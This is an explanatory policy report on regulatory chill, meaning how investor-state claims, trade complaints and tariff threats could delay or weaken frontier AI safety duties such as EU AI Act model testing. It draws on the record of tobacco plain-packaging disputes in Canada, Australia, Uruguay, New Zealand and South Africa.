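# Trade and Investment Pressure as a Brake on Frontier AI Safety Rules

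## What regulatory chill is, and which AI safety rules it could affect

Suppose a government drafts a law that requires developers of the most advanced AI models to test them for dangerous capabilities before release. The country has no such developers, so nearly every company the law would cover is foreign. While ministries are reviewing the draft, trade officials warn that one of those companies might bring a claim under an investment treaty, or that its home government might respond with tariffs. The government delays the draft for a year, then replaces the testing requirement with a recommendation.

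If fear of the claim or the tariffs caused that change, this is a case of regulatory chill, in which a government delays, weakens, drops or fails to enforce a rule because it fears a trade or investment challenge or retaliation. The main difficulty is showing that fear was the cause. The draft might also have lost its testing duty because local software firms lobbied against it, or because nobody had yet worked out reliable tests, and outsiders may not be able to tell which of these happened.

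### Four forms of chill

Researchers developed the idea of regulatory chill in debates over investment treaties, mostly about environmental and health rules. Tienhaara (2011), in *Regulatory Chill and the Threat of Arbitration*, gave an early account from political science and complained that legal scholars had often dismissed the subject too soon. Chill concerns how arbitration influences policy, which can happen even if an investor never files a claim. Tietje and Baetens (2014), in *Investment Protection and ISDS in TTIP Study*, which assessed a proposed EU–US trade agreement from the Dutch perspective, defined chill in a way researchers could try to test, as a state's failure "to enact or enforce bona fide regulatory measures" because of an actual or perceived threat of investment arbitration. The term has since spread well beyond campaigners and academics. Banque de France's *Investor‑state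 dispute settlement mechanisms* (2026) applies it to governments that hesitate over climate policy because fossil fuel investors could claim compensation. All of these definitions concern investment claims. Extending them to tariffs and other retaliation is reasonable, but the older evidence mostly doesn't cover it.

In anticipatory chill, the earliest form, officials avoid a type of rule from the start because they expect a challenge. The ministry in the example never drafts the testing duty. Tietje and Baetens consider this form serious and the hardest to establish, because a researcher would have to identify a rule that never existed and show that treaty risk is the reason it doesn't exist.

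Response chill occurs when a government changes a specific rule after someone threatens or files a challenge to it, so it leaves more evidence. One of Tietje and Baetens's cases comes from the Canadian province of New Brunswick, which began considering public car insurance in 2003. Canadian and foreign insurance companies warned that the plan would force them into international trade and investment disputes. In June 2004 the premier announced that the government would not go ahead. This looks like chill, but no document establishes why the government stopped. A committee of the legislature had already concluded that the plan complied with the relevant agreements, and four other provinces had run public schemes for over thirty years. The industry also had many domestic members and could have stopped the plan by ordinary political means.

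Precedential chill occurs when a government holds back because another country is facing a challenge over a similar rule. The usual example is New Zealand, which put off plain cigarette packaging while the tobacco company Philip Morris pursued a case against Australia. Tietje and Baetens, however, reserve the term for a government that rolls a rule back after a dispute has ended. In a 2021 review of tobacco, alcohol and food policy, *International investment liberalization, transnational corporations and NCD prevention policy non-decisions*, Milsom, Smith and colleagues extend it to rollbacks after another country's loss, and count New Zealand's wait as response chill. A company that sells much the same product everywhere, as developers of frontier (the most capable) AI models do, may find even a weak case against the first country to regulate worth bringing if it delays similar rules in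 ten others.

Enforcement chill occurs when a government keeps a rule but delays or softens investigations, orders or fines for fear of retaliation. Researchers have given this form less attention than the others, although Tietje and Baetens's definition includes a failure to enforce. They cite a count of concluded cases at ICSID, the World Bank's arbitration centre, in which 47% of disputes arose from the acts of ministries or agencies and only 9% from legislation. If that pattern carries over to AI, a regulator's order to a particular company is more likely to bring a claim than the statute behind it, so enforcement chill may deserve more attention. It is also easy to mistake for a shortage of staff, which can also lead a regulator to open few investigations.

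### Caution, treaty compliance and bad rules

Officials can take a treaty seriously without any chill occurring. *Internalisation of International Investment Agreements in Public Policymaking* (Schram, Friel and colleagues, 2018) set out the framework that much later public-health work draws on. In this framework, policymakers first absorb investment agreements as one consideration among others, and chill is one possible response. They might also carry on with the rule as planned, or redesign it to reach the same goal with less legal risk. For example, if a ministry's lawyers review the testing duty and the ministry then tightens its definitions and adds a right of appeal without weakening it, the ministry has been cautious but no chill has occurred.

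Treaties are also meant to deter some measures. If the draft exempted domestic developers from testing and the government removed the exemption on legal advice, the treaty would have worked as intended, since states sign these agreements partly to stop one another from discriminating against foreign firms. Berge and Berger (2019), in *Does investor-state dispute settlement lead to regulatory chill?*, a working paper on environmental regulation, argue that treaties become a problem when their effects go beyond what the signatories set out to achieve. They add that some chill may be "sound risk management" by states that cannot predict the cost of their actions. That seems right from a finance ministry's point of view, but a government can manage public money sensibly and still leave people without a protection it thought they needed.

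Foreign companies often know more about their models than the ministry does, and their objection to a test may be correct. If officials drop the test because the companies have persuaded them that it measures nothing useful, this is not regulatory chill, even if a threat arrived the same week. Nor is it regulatory chill to drop a rule that domestic courts would have struck down anyway. Tietje and Baetens point out that governments may fear their own courts more than arbitrators, because a domestic court can invalidate a measure as well as award compensation.

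All of this depends on the phrase "bona fide", which Tietje and Baetens admit states, investors and campaigners will read differently. AI makes the problem worse because a law that applies only above a very high level of computing power is neutral on its face, but in most countries it will cover foreign companies and hardly any domestic ones. The regulator may see that threshold as simply where the dangerous models are, but to the companies' home government it can look like discrimination. To judge who is right, it is more useful to ask whether a domestic developer with a similar model would face the same duty than to count the foreign firms covered, which cannot settle the question.

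### The safety duties at stake

Frontier AI safety obligations are legal duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, such as risk assessment, testing, incident reporting and security. The main example outside the United States is the EU's AI Act, which places documentation and copyright duties on developers of all general-purpose models. The European Commission's guidelines define these as models that can generate language and were trained with over 10^23 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic), according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*.

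The Act places heavier safety duties on developers of models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses such risk once its training has used more than 10^25 operations, a hundred times the general threshold. The developer must then evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it behave dangerously). It must also assess and reduce the systemic risks it finds, report serious incidents to the authorities and keep the model secure.

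These duties began to apply in August 2025, but for a year the Commission had no power to investigate or fine anyone over them, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). Since 2 August 2026, the Commission, acting through its AI Office, has been able to demand documents, access a model to evaluate it and order a developer to reduce a risk, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a client note from the law firm WSGR. It can also fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so the maximum for a company with €20 billion in turnover is €600 million. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* adds that the Commission can restrict a model's access to the market and can fine a company just for refusing an information request. The powers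 apply wherever a company is headquartered, and the article names the American companies OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as within reach.

Two other parts of the Act are easy to confuse with these duties. Rules requiring chatbots to identify themselves and deepfakes to carry labels took effect on the same day in August, as the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announced. These rules are about informing users, so a foreign complaint about them is not evidence of pressure on model testing. The Act also regulates "high-risk" uses of AI, such as hiring, and the EU has postponed that part. The postponement did not directly affect the Commission's powers over general-purpose models, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* noted when the postponement was still a proposal. Lawfare also reported that the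 policy group Pour Demain found the AI Office's projected staff and budget looked inadequate for the work. If the office later proves slow, a lack of resources could therefore explain it without any pressure from tariffs.

Similar duties exist inside the United States. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027. These laws make it harder to argue that a duty to manage and report the risks of frontier models inherently targets American companies, though a foreign regulator could still apply such a duty unfairly.

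### Four channels of pressure

Outside pressure on rules like these can come as investor claims, complaints under trade agreements, tariffs, or withheld technology and investment.

Investor–state dispute settlement (ISDS) lets a foreign investor sue a government directly, usually for money, before an international tribunal instead of the country's own courts. The investor and the state each appoint one arbitrator and agree on a third. *Technology-Based Disputes and Investment Treaty Arbitration* (Lightfoot, Nascimbene and Kryvoi, 2026) counts more than 2,500 signed treaties that give investors rights of this kind. A tribunal cannot repeal a safety law, but it can make the state pay for the harm the law did to the investment. Milsom and colleagues report that awards averaged $250 million between 2010 and 2020 and generally come to about 40% of what investors claim. A state's defence typically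 costs upwards of $8 million. Tribunals need not follow one another's decisions, and the system has no proper appeal, so a government lawyer often can't confidently tell a minister that a rule would survive a challenge. The minister may then give up a rule that would have survived.

Investors who challenge regulation rely mostly on two treaty standards. One is fair and equitable treatment, which protects them against arbitrary conduct, such as a ban without reasons or a hearing. In some readings it also protects their "legitimate expectations", for instance when a state promises a company certain conditions and then breaks the promise. Almost 95% of investment treaties contain the standard, according to Lightfoot and colleagues, but how much it protects depends heavily on the wording. The US–Korea trade agreement ties it to the minimum standard in customary international law, which is narrower.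 Tribunals have also accepted that no investor can expect the law to stay the same.

Indirect expropriation occurs when a measure destroys most of an investment's value but leaves the investor's title intact. Lower profits are not enough. In *Pope & Talbot v. Canada*, the tribunal rejected an expropriation claim over export quotas that had cut a company's profits, because the company could still sell abroad and make money. According to Tietje and Baetens, tribunals consider a measure's purpose, whether it is proportionate and how severely it interferes with the investment. Most hold that a good-faith, non-discriminatory rule in the public interest is not expropriation. A few have considered only the economic effect, most notably in *Metalclad v. Mexico*, where the authorities kept a hazardous waste landfill from operating. For AI rules this remains mostly theoretical, because technology companies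 have brought few treaty claims so far, and most of those do not concern new regulation.

Trade agreements are between governments, so a company's home state has to bring the complaint. Some agreements contain a source-code clause, which bars governments from requiring access to software source code, and sometimes algorithms, as a condition of market access. A regulator's demand to inspect a model's internals could breach such a clause. Other provisions restrict technical standards that burden trade more than necessary.

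A home state can raise tariffs on goods unrelated to AI, such as cars or wine, so that the exporters of those goods ask their own government to drop the testing rule. The United States has a standing procedure for such measures in Section 301 of its Trade Act of 1974, and it does not have to convince an independent tribunal before it acts.

Finally, companies and their home states can withhold things a country wants. A developer can keep its newest model out of a market or cancel a data centre, and its government can restrict exports of advanced chips. Tobacco and food companies have used investment in a similar way. In the 1990s, British American Tobacco delayed completing the largest foreign investment in Uzbekistan until the government halved cigarette excise rates and replaced a proposed advertising ban and other planned restrictions with the company's own voluntary code. In Fiji, the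 government reportedly dropped the idea of regulating the food supply after food companies threatened to move their investments abroad. Milsom and colleagues, who collected both cases, suspect that this kind of pressure is more widespread than chill from arbitration. They found very little research on it, because most of the literature they reviewed was about ISDS.

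## How a threat enters a government's decision, and how chill can be detected

A government that takes a threat seriously has to compare what the rule is worth with what the threat might cost. For an investor claim, it should adopt the rule if

B > p × (L + q × A)

where

- B is the rule's benefit to the country over its whole life,
- p is the chance that an investor brings a claim,
- L is the cost of defending the claim, which the state bears even if it wins,
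- q is the chance that the state loses once there is a claim, and
- A is the award it then has to pay.

Berge and Berger assume that governments weigh claims in roughly this way, and they include damage to a country's reputation in the harm a claim can do. Some of that damage belongs in L because it doesn't depend on losing the case. *What Explains the Low Success Rate of Investor-State Disputes?* (Pelc 2017) cites evidence that foreign investment falls after a dispute even when the state wins.

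### An invented example

The figures in this example are invented, and amounts of money are in millions. A testing rule for frontier models brings benefits of 40 a year for ten years, so B is 400. After that, the technology has moved on and the rule is useless. The chance of a claim is 0.5, the legal cost is 30, the chance of losing is 0.1 and the award would be 3,000. If a claim arrives, the state expects to pay 30 + 0.1 × 3,000 = 330. The expected cost today is therefore 0.5 × 330 = 165, and adopting the rule now yields an expected net benefit of 400 − 165 = 235.

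An award of that size would be exceptional but not absurd. Berge and Berger mention an award of almost $1.8 billion against Ecuador, roughly equal to the country's health budget. The government's chance of losing is also realistic, since Pelc found that investors win fewer than 10% of the indirect expropriation claims they bring against democracies.

Suppose another country is already defending the same rule, and a ruling in two years will settle the law for everyone. A government that waits gives up two years of benefits and has eight left, worth 320. If the other country wins (probability 0.9), the government adopts the rule without fear of a claim. If the other country loses, the government drops the rule and gets nothing. Waiting therefore has an expected value of 0.9 × 320 = 288, which is 53 more than adopting now. A sensible government would wait even though it would probably win, as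 New Zealand and South Africa did during the challenges to Australia's tobacco packaging law.

With these numbers, waiting is better only if the ruling in the other case comes within about three and a half years. The cases in Berge and Berger's data took 3.78 years on average, so a government that started waiting on the day of filing could expect to do slightly worse than if it had adopted the rule at once. A ruling may also settle very little, for instance if the tribunal dismisses the case for lack of jurisdiction without judging the rule.

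Economists have studied this kind of delay outside treaty disputes. *The Value of Waiting in Lawmaking* (Parisi, Fon and Ghei, 2001) treats a new law as an investment that the state can't fully recover if the law turns out badly, which gives lawmakers a reason to wait for better information. According to later work summarised by Fagan and Khan, delay makes sense only when lawmaking costs are sunk, the legal environment is getting clearer, the rule's value is growing, and its short-term benefits are small.

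That last condition could easily fail for frontier AI. If the first two years of testing were worth 100 each and the other eight 25 each, the total benefit would still be 400, but waiting would yield only 180, so the government should act now. Parisi and colleagues also allow for what lawmakers learn by putting a law into practice, which would be a lot for a regulator that has never run a test.

Tariffs change the calculation much more. If the government faced a 20% chance of tariffs that would cost the country 5,000, instead of the claim, the expected cost would be 1,000. That is far more than the rule is worth, so the government wouldn't adopt it. Any chance of tariffs above 8% would block the rule. Waiting for a ruling elsewhere wouldn't help, because no ruling will remove the threat. The government can lower its chance of losing a claim by drafting the rule carefully and collecting evidence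 for it, but careful drafting may not lower the chance of tariffs.

### Guesswork and bluffing

In practice, nobody gives the minister reliable values for p and q. If officials put the chance of losing at 0.3 instead of 0.1, the expected cost of the claim rises to 465 and the rule fails. A company that wants to stop the rule may therefore only need to persuade officials that they are more likely to lose.

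*Regulatory Chill in a Warming World* (Tienhaara, 2017) argues that an investor could quite feasibly bluff a government. Officials have little time, and those who know least about investment law are the least likely to recognise a bluff. Law firms openly advertise ISDS as a lobbying aid. Governments also get their own advice, and Toby Landau, a leading arbitration lawyer, has said that several have asked him how a planned policy might fare in investor claims. He considers this clear evidence of chill, though asking for advice is not chill in itself.

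### Janeba's model

The formula takes the chance of a claim as given, although investors choose whether to sue. Janeba (2016), in *Regulatory Chill and the Effect of Investor State Dispute Settlements*, built an economic model of both sides' choices. A foreign firm first makes an investment that it can't recover. A vaguely worded treaty entitles it to compensation only in some circumstances. The firm and the government know whether those circumstances apply, but the tribunal doesn't. The government can leave the firm alone, regulate it and pay compensation, or regulate it and pay nothing. If it pays nothing, the firm can sue. The tribunal has a fixed probability of ruling correctly, which is the same whether or not compensation is owed, and it makes the loser pay the costs.

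In this model, chill occurs when a firm has no right to compensation but would sue anyway. This requires a tribunal of middling accuracy and a cost of losing that is lower than the compensation at stake. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the compensation is 100 and losing costs the firm 25. If the tribunal is right 70% of the time, a firm with no valid claim has a 30% chance of gaining 100 and a 70% chance of losing 25. It expects to gain 12.5, so it sues. The government expects to lose 0.3 × 125 = 37.5, so it gives up any rule that would prevent less harm than that. If the tribunal were right 90% of the time, the same firm would expect to lose 12.5, so it would not sue and the government would regulate.

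In the model, high litigation costs also prevent chill when accuracy is middling, because they deter the firm from suing. This is less reassuring in practice, because a state that wins an arbitration may still have to pay a large legal bill.

Having to pay compensation doesn't always deter the government from regulating. If the firm is entitled to 100 and the tribunal is accurate, the government will regulate and pay voluntarily whenever the rule prevents more than 100 of harm. Janeba therefore accepts part of the case for investment treaties, because a state can still afford its most valuable rules and the rules at risk are those with moderate benefits.

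A more surprising result is that governments never regulate too little for the world as a whole, counting the firm's profits along with the host country's welfare. Suppose the compensation of 100 covers the firm's whole loss. A rule that prevents less than 37.5 of harm then destroys more value than it protects, so the world is better off without it, even if the host country isn't.

This depends on all the harm falling in the host country, which is doubtful for frontier AI. If a rule prevented 30 of harm at home and 200 abroad, the government would still drop it to avoid the lawsuit, leaving the world worse off. Janeba also leaves out the possibility that a case against one country discourages others from regulating. The model assumes that the tribunal's accuracy and the cost of litigation don't depend on how much harm is at stake, which Janeba acknowledges is a simplification.

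### Treaties are supposed to deter governments

Defenders of investment treaties can reply that the treaties are meant to deter governments. In Janeba's model, a government not bound by any treaty or court always regulates once the firm has invested, because it ignores the firm's losses. Firms foresee this, so too few invest. *Defrosting Regulatory Chill*, an article on energy disputes, compares the intended restraint to the ropes with which Ulysses had his men tie him to the mast so that he could not follow the Sirens. The argument is stronger for the owner of a power station, who can't move it after a hostile law passes, than for an AI developer that serves the country from data centres elsewhere.

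Some supporters also expect that fear of claims will improve the rule of law more generally, by leading governments to build their treaty duties into everyday decisions. Calamita and Berman (2022), in *The Internalisation of Investment Treaties and the Rule of Law Promise*, say that empirical research has never backed this. So the evidence that deterrence has benefits is at least as weak as the evidence for chill.

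The Ulysses comparison also treats the state as one person. After examining 25 years of disputes, *Defrosting Regulatory Chill* concludes that politicians often leave someone else to pay, and that countries where power changes hands more often tend to prolong cases. In the testing example, ministers who counted only half of the award would see an expected cost of 90, so adopting the rule at once would yield 310, which is more than waiting would. Ministers are less able to leave the effects of tariffs to their successors, since tariffs can hurt exporters within months, while the same ministers are still in office.

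### Why chill is hard to observe

Anticipatory chill leaves no draft to study. Even when a draft exists, officials are reluctant to admit they gave up a worthwhile measure out of fear. Tienhaara points out that admitting this is especially awkward for a government still signing treaties with the same arbitration clauses. Investors have no obvious reason to publicise a successful threat either.

The cases that do become public may therefore be unusual. Berge and Berger suspect that researchers have often picked cases because chill seemed to have occurred, and that the few cases with enough public information to study are relatively extreme. Researchers can use such cases to learn how chill works, but not how often it happens. A failure to find chill is also hard to interpret. Vytiaganets (2022) designed a method to look for chill in the tobacco laws of five former Soviet states and found no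 direct evidence of it, but accepted that some evidence may not be public.

Threats that succeed create another gap in the record, because nobody has to carry them out. Drezner (2003), in *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion*, explains that if a target would rather concede than suffer sanctions, it has an incentive to concede before they begin. He tested this on 195 episodes in which the United States threatened or imposed sanctions over trade barriers, labour standards or environmental protection. In 69% of them, the United States never imposed the sanctions. Targets made significant concessions in 67% of those episodes, compared with 42% of the episodes in which it did impose them.

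The closest parallel to tariff threats over AI rules is a set of 86 trade disputes under Section 301. The success rate was 56% for threats alone and 33% for imposed sanctions, a difference that narrowly misses statistical significance even at the loose 10% level. In the labour and environmental cases, the United States was pressing other countries to raise their standards. The data therefore show that governments change policy under threat, but not how often they give up a protective rule. They also show why counting imposed tariffs is a poor way to measure pressure, since a country that never faced any may have given in to a threat.

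Counting the cases that investors win is misleading for a similar reason. Officials who defend ISDS often say that investors lose most of their claims. Pelc replies that an investor may profit from a lost case if it discourages regulation, so the investor will sue when the expected award plus the value of that deterrence exceeds the legal cost. In the testing example, an investor with a 1% chance of winning would have an expected award of 30. If its legal bill were also 30, any profit from delayed rules in other countries would make the claim worthwhile.

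Pelc's data on 742 disputes fit this account. Investors settled 12% of indirect expropriation claims, which mostly target regulation, compared with 31% of claims over outright seizures. They were also less likely to win the indirect claims. But as Pelc recognises, governments have less reason to settle weak claims, so the low settlement rate doesn't prove that investors wanted delay. Even if an investor did want to deter a government, the government may not have been deterred.

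Researchers can also look for chill more indirectly, in share prices. Maffett, Milone and Rao (2025), in *The Impact of Foreign Investors’ Challenges to Domestic Regulations*, found that when an investor challenges a rule covering a whole industry, the shares of firms in that industry rise significantly. They saw the same rise among domestic firms without ready access to ISDS, so hopes of an award can't explain it. The effect was concentrated in developed countries. This is good evidence that shareholders expect lighter regulation after a claim, although they can be wrong about what a government will do.

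### Five tests of attribution

None of these methods can establish why one government changed one rule. For that, five tests help to separate chill from its rival explanations.

1. There was a specific threat. A company or government linked a definite consequence to a definite rule. A tariff threat over digital taxes is not, on its own, a threat over model testing.
2. The officials who made the decision knew about it. A warning that never left the trade ministry can't explain what an AI regulator did.
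3. The timing fits. The government changed course after the threat, and had not already planned to. This is weak evidence by itself, because companies may choose to threaten a government that they can see wavering.
4. There is direct evidence of motive, such as minutes, legal advice or interviews like those that researchers held with officials in Ontario. Public statements need some care, since a minister may prefer to blame foreigners for a concession to local firms.
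5. Governments or rules that faced no threat fared differently. If unthreatened governments weakened the same duty at the same time, a shared cause such as late technical standards is more likely. The comparison is less clean if a case against one country has frightened the others too.

New Brunswick's abandoned insurance plan passes the first three tests but not the fourth, because no document establishes the motive. There is also no good comparison for the fifth, because the provinces with public insurance had adopted it decades before the threats.

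Even good evidence of motive may point to several causes. Tienhaara notes that investors combine legal threats with ordinary lobbying and warnings that they will leave, and that these can reinforce one another. A threat can matter even when it is not the only cause, if the government would have kept the rule without it.

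## Tobacco: packaging laws under trade and investment challenge

Tobacco packaging is a good case for studying regulatory chill because a few companies fought nearly the same rule in many countries, and some governments left detailed records of how they responded. Plain packaging laws remove logos, brand colours and promotional text from cigarette packs. The brand name stays, in a standard typeface, next to large health warnings.

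Canada considered requiring plain packaging for tobacco in the early 1990s. In 1994, Philip Morris International and R.J. Reynolds threatened to bring an investment claim under the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA), which had just taken effect, and the government dropped the proposal. *Regulatory Chill* (Kelsey, 2018) cites work by the constitutional scholar David Schneiderman that links the two events. Curran and Eckhardt later also concluded that the threats strongly influenced the decision. However, in 1995 Canada's Supreme Court struck down most of the country's ban on tobacco advertising on free-speech grounds, so the government also had reason to fear a challenge in its own courts. No tribunal ruled on whether plain packaging would have breached NAFTA.

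### Three challenges to Australia's law

Australia was the first country to adopt plain packaging. Its government announced the plan in April 2010, Parliament passed it in November 2011, and it took effect on 1 December 2012. The law also requires health warnings on 75% of the front of the pack and 90% of the back (Peruga, López and colleagues, 2021, *Tobacco control policies in the 21st century*). Philip Morris Asia gave notice of a treaty claim in June 2011, before the bill reached Parliament, but the government went ahead with the law.

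Tobacco companies first challenged the law in Australia's High Court, arguing that it took their trademarks without the fair compensation the constitution requires. The court rejected this argument six to one in August 2012. The companies had lost most of the use of their branding, but the majority held that nobody else had acquired any property as a result.

Philip Morris Asia, a Hong Kong company, challenged Australia's plain packaging law under a 1993 investment treaty between Australia and Hong Kong. It argued that the law expropriated its investment and treated it unfairly. But Philip Morris had only placed its Australian business under the Hong Kong company in February 2011, ten months after the government announced the plan. In December 2015 the tribunal held that this was an abuse of process, because the company had restructured to gain treaty protection for a dispute it could already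 foresee. The tribunal therefore declined jurisdiction and never decided whether plain packaging breached the treaty. A company that had owned its Australian business through Hong Kong all along might have obtained a ruling on that question.

Five governments complained about Australia's plain packaging law at the World Trade Organization (WTO) after heavy lobbying by the tobacco industry. Ukraine filed the first complaint in March 2012 but later withdrew, while Honduras, the Dominican Republic, Cuba and Indonesia continued. They argued that the law restricted trade more than necessary and interfered unjustifiably with the use of trademarks. Unlike the investment tribunal, the WTO panel judged the law itself, and it found for Australia in 2018. The Appellate Body upheld the result in June 2020, more than seven years after the law took effect. Both bodies accepted that plain packaging was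 likely to improve public health and did not restrict trade unfairly.

Published figures for what these disputes cost Australia differ, partly because they cover different things. *Trade challenges at the World Trade Organization to national noncommunicable disease prevention* (Barlow, Labonte and colleagues, 2018) cites a report of more than US$50 million for the trade and investment disputes combined. Documents that the government later released under freedom of information law put the Philip Morris arbitration alone at about A$24 million, half of which the company had to repay. Australia won the arbitration without having to defend its policy on the merits, but it still paid about A$12 million and had to fund its defence for years without knowing whether it would recover any of the money.

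### Uruguay's win on the merits

Philip Morris had already sued Uruguay in February 2010, under the country's treaty with Switzerland. Uruguay, which had not adopted plain packaging at the time, required picture warnings on 80% of the front and back of packs. It also allowed only one version of each brand, so a company could no longer sell a "light" or "gold" variety next to the standard one. Philip Morris argued that these rules expropriated its trademarks and breached its right to fair treatment.

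The tribunal rejected the claim on the merits in July 2016. All three arbitrators agreed there had been no expropriation, because the trademarks kept enough of their value. On legitimate expectations, the tribunal said that companies selling something as dangerous as tobacco should have "no expectation that new and more onerous regulations will not be imposed", according to the extracts in Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Investment Treaty Disputes*. One arbitrator thought the single-version rule was arbitrary, so the result was closer than the headlines suggested. The tribunal ordered Philip Morris to pay $7 million towards Uruguay's legal costs of about $10.3 million.

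Some defenders of investment arbitration think these two defeats settled the argument about regulatory chill. Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *After Philipp Morris II the regulatory chill argument failed yet again* (2016) argues this and complains that critics of the system went quiet after Philip Morris lost. The defeats are good evidence that a well-made health law can survive a claim, but much weaker evidence about chill, because the Uruguay case took more than six years and the Australian one more than four, and other governments had to decide what to do in the meantime.

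### New Zealand and South Africa wait

New Zealand's government said in March 2011 that it might align its tobacco packaging law with Australia's. The New Zealand law took effect seven years later. Kelsey traced what happened in between using Cabinet papers, which are the best direct evidence of motive in any of the tobacco cases.

New Zealand's Cabinet agreed in February 2013 to legislate for plain packaging. The paper before ministers acknowledged that a legal challenge was possible, predicted that Australia's cases would have clarified the position by the time the law was ready, and noted that ministers could delay the law if they had not. The next day the prime minister said that the law might not go ahead if Australia lost. When a Cabinet committee approved the bill that December, it noted that the timing of enactment would have to take account of progress at the WTO. The bill went to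 Parliament without a start date. A parliamentary committee reported on it in August 2014, and Parliament then took no further action on it for over a year.

New Zealand's bill began to advance again as the rulings came in. Philip Morris Asia lost its case against Australia in December 2015, and the bill had its second reading in June 2016 and became law that September. In May 2017 news leaked that Australia had won before the WTO panel, and New Zealand adopted its detailed regulations within weeks. The law took effect on 14 March 2018, the last date the Act allowed.

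Tobacco companies also made specific threats. British American Tobacco's New Zealand company warned that the law would entitle companies in its group to an award requiring New Zealand to repeal it, pay substantial compensation, or both. Imperial Tobacco refused to rule out legal action.

If New Zealand had moved at Australia's pace from March 2011, its law would have taken effect in late 2013. The disputes therefore delayed the law by roughly four years at most, and probably by less, because the government was already lukewarm in March 2011, three months before Philip Morris Asia gave notice of its claim. Kelsey also blames industry lobbying and a policymaking system that favours the least burdensome option. She had assisted claimants in a legal challenge to a trade agreement, and the government's expert in that case preferred to call such caution "prudent decisions based on risk assessment".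 Under the definition of chill used here, a decision can be both prudent and an example of chill.

Australia, which was being sued, legislated in less than half the time New Zealand took while watching the cases. A simple account of regulatory chill does not easily explain this, and political commitment clearly mattered a great deal. Still, New Zealand's ministers wrote that they might wait for the rulings, and the law moved forward when the rulings arrived. This strongly suggests that the cases caused at least part of the delay.

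The evidence from South Africa is thinner. Milsom, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Do international trade and investment agreements generate regulatory chill in public health*, held 35 interviews with 36 people between April 2019 and February 2020. Ten worked in the health department and seven in the trade department, and the rest included academics, campaigners and three people from food and alcohol companies. Trade officials told them that the government had delayed plain packaging for about two years until it knew the outcome of Australia's investment and WTO cases. One explained that if an investor won against Australia, "you could just see them lining up in South Africa". The government also didn't want to spend money on a rule it might have to reverse.

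This is useful testimony from people close to the decision, but the researchers designed the study to examine food and alcohol policy, and tobacco came up because some interviewees happened to know about it. The article quotes only one trade official on the delay and cites no internal document confirming that it lasted two years. Milsom and colleagues also acknowledge that they reached few senior political figures and that interviewees may have held things back. The interviews ended before the final WTO ruling, so the officials must have been thinking of the panel's 2018 decision.

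A later delay in South Africa also suggests that the disputes were only one obstacle. The government published a draft tobacco bill in 2018 but did not introduce it in Parliament until December 2022, two and a half years after Australia's last victory.

The main findings on food and alcohol are arguably more relevant to AI than those on tobacco. Most officials who worked only on food and alcohol had not considered investor claims, even though senior health officials knew about the tobacco cases. They worried more about WTO rules, and they delayed front-of-pack food labels while they gathered evidence to defend the labels. Fear of investor claims had not spread within the health department, so there is no reason to assume that an AI regulator will automatically share it.

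### How far the delay spread

New Zealand and South Africa might be unusual. *The Chilling Effect of International Investment Disputes* (Moehlecke 2020, *International Studies Quarterly*) looks more broadly at how disputes affect governments that are not party to them. The dissertation version, *Information and risk*, used monthly data on 95 countries from 1973 to 2016 to compare how fast different anti-smoking policies spread. While international cases were running, the challenged policies spread more slowly than comparable unchallenged ones. The disputes over packaging and warning labels therefore seem to have delayed those rules without slowing tobacco control as a whole.

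Moehlecke also used interviews and documents to find out why. Governments with little experience of arbitration waited for more information, much as in the waiting calculation described earlier. Once the information arrived, developed countries adopted the disputed policies promptly, but developing countries did not.

The comparison with unchallenged policies is a strength, because a general loss of interest in tobacco control would have slowed both groups. But companies sue over the rules they expect to hurt them most, and those rules may spread slowly anyway because the same companies lobby hardest against them. The data also include very few disputes, even though they cover many countries and months. The finding about developing countries needs particular care, because the data end in 2016, a year or so after the Philip Morris Asia ruling and while the WTO case was still open. Some of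 those governments may have needed more time. Thailand, for example, passed an act in 2017 that allowed it to require plain packaging, and required all tobacco products to comply by September 2019, according to Tobacco in Australia's *International flow on effects*.

Some poorer countries received crude threats. Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Threats and allegations* describes a 2013 letter in which Philip Morris warned Togo of an "incalculable amount of international trade litigation". In Gabon, British American Tobacco wrote that a proposed 2012 decree on text warnings would breach trade and investment agreements. Gabon didn't adopt the decree until 2016, but by then it required picture warnings, which are stronger. The Campaign opposes the tobacco industry and had an incentive to collect the worst cases. Neither example shows why the government took so long to act.

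Ireland and the United Kingdom, however, both passed plain packaging laws in March 2015, before any international tribunal had ruled. British ministers had paused in 2013, saying they wanted to see what effect the policy had in Australia. A dataset of adoption dates would not show whether a government waited because it was worried about lawsuits or because it wanted to know if the policy worked.

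### What ended the wait

The rulings mattered most in the countries with the best evidence. South African trade officials said that Australia's win over Philip Morris Asia had made the government much more confident, even though the tribunal had not ruled on the merits. They gave the WTO outcome equal weight because WTO rulings are usually followed in later cases. *Dilemmas in the implementation of the World Health Organization Framework Convention* argues more generally that litigation delays the policy at first, but favourable rulings gradually settle that it is legal. Such rulings require some government to be willing to be sued first.

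Governments could also rely on the World Health Organization's Framework Convention on Tobacco Control, which took effect in 2005 and now covers more than 90% of the world's population. Guidelines adopted by its members in 2008 recommend plain packaging, although the treaty itself does not require it. In the Uruguay case, the tribunal stressed that Uruguay had acted to meet national and international obligations to protect health. It also rejected one of the industry's frequent arguments by accepting that a small country could rely on evidence gathered under the convention instead of producing its own studies.

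Outside money helped Uruguay keep defending its tobacco rules. In 2010 its government reportedly considered softening them to end the dispute, and Bloomberg Philanthropies, the foundation of the American businessman Michael Bloomberg, then offered support for the defence. In 2015 Bloomberg Philanthropies and the Gates Foundation set up a fund to help poorer countries defend their tobacco laws. The fund started with $4 million, less than half of what Uruguay spent on one case. That could not have paid for many full defences, but it could pay for the early legal advice a ministry needs to judge whether a threatened claim is a bluff.

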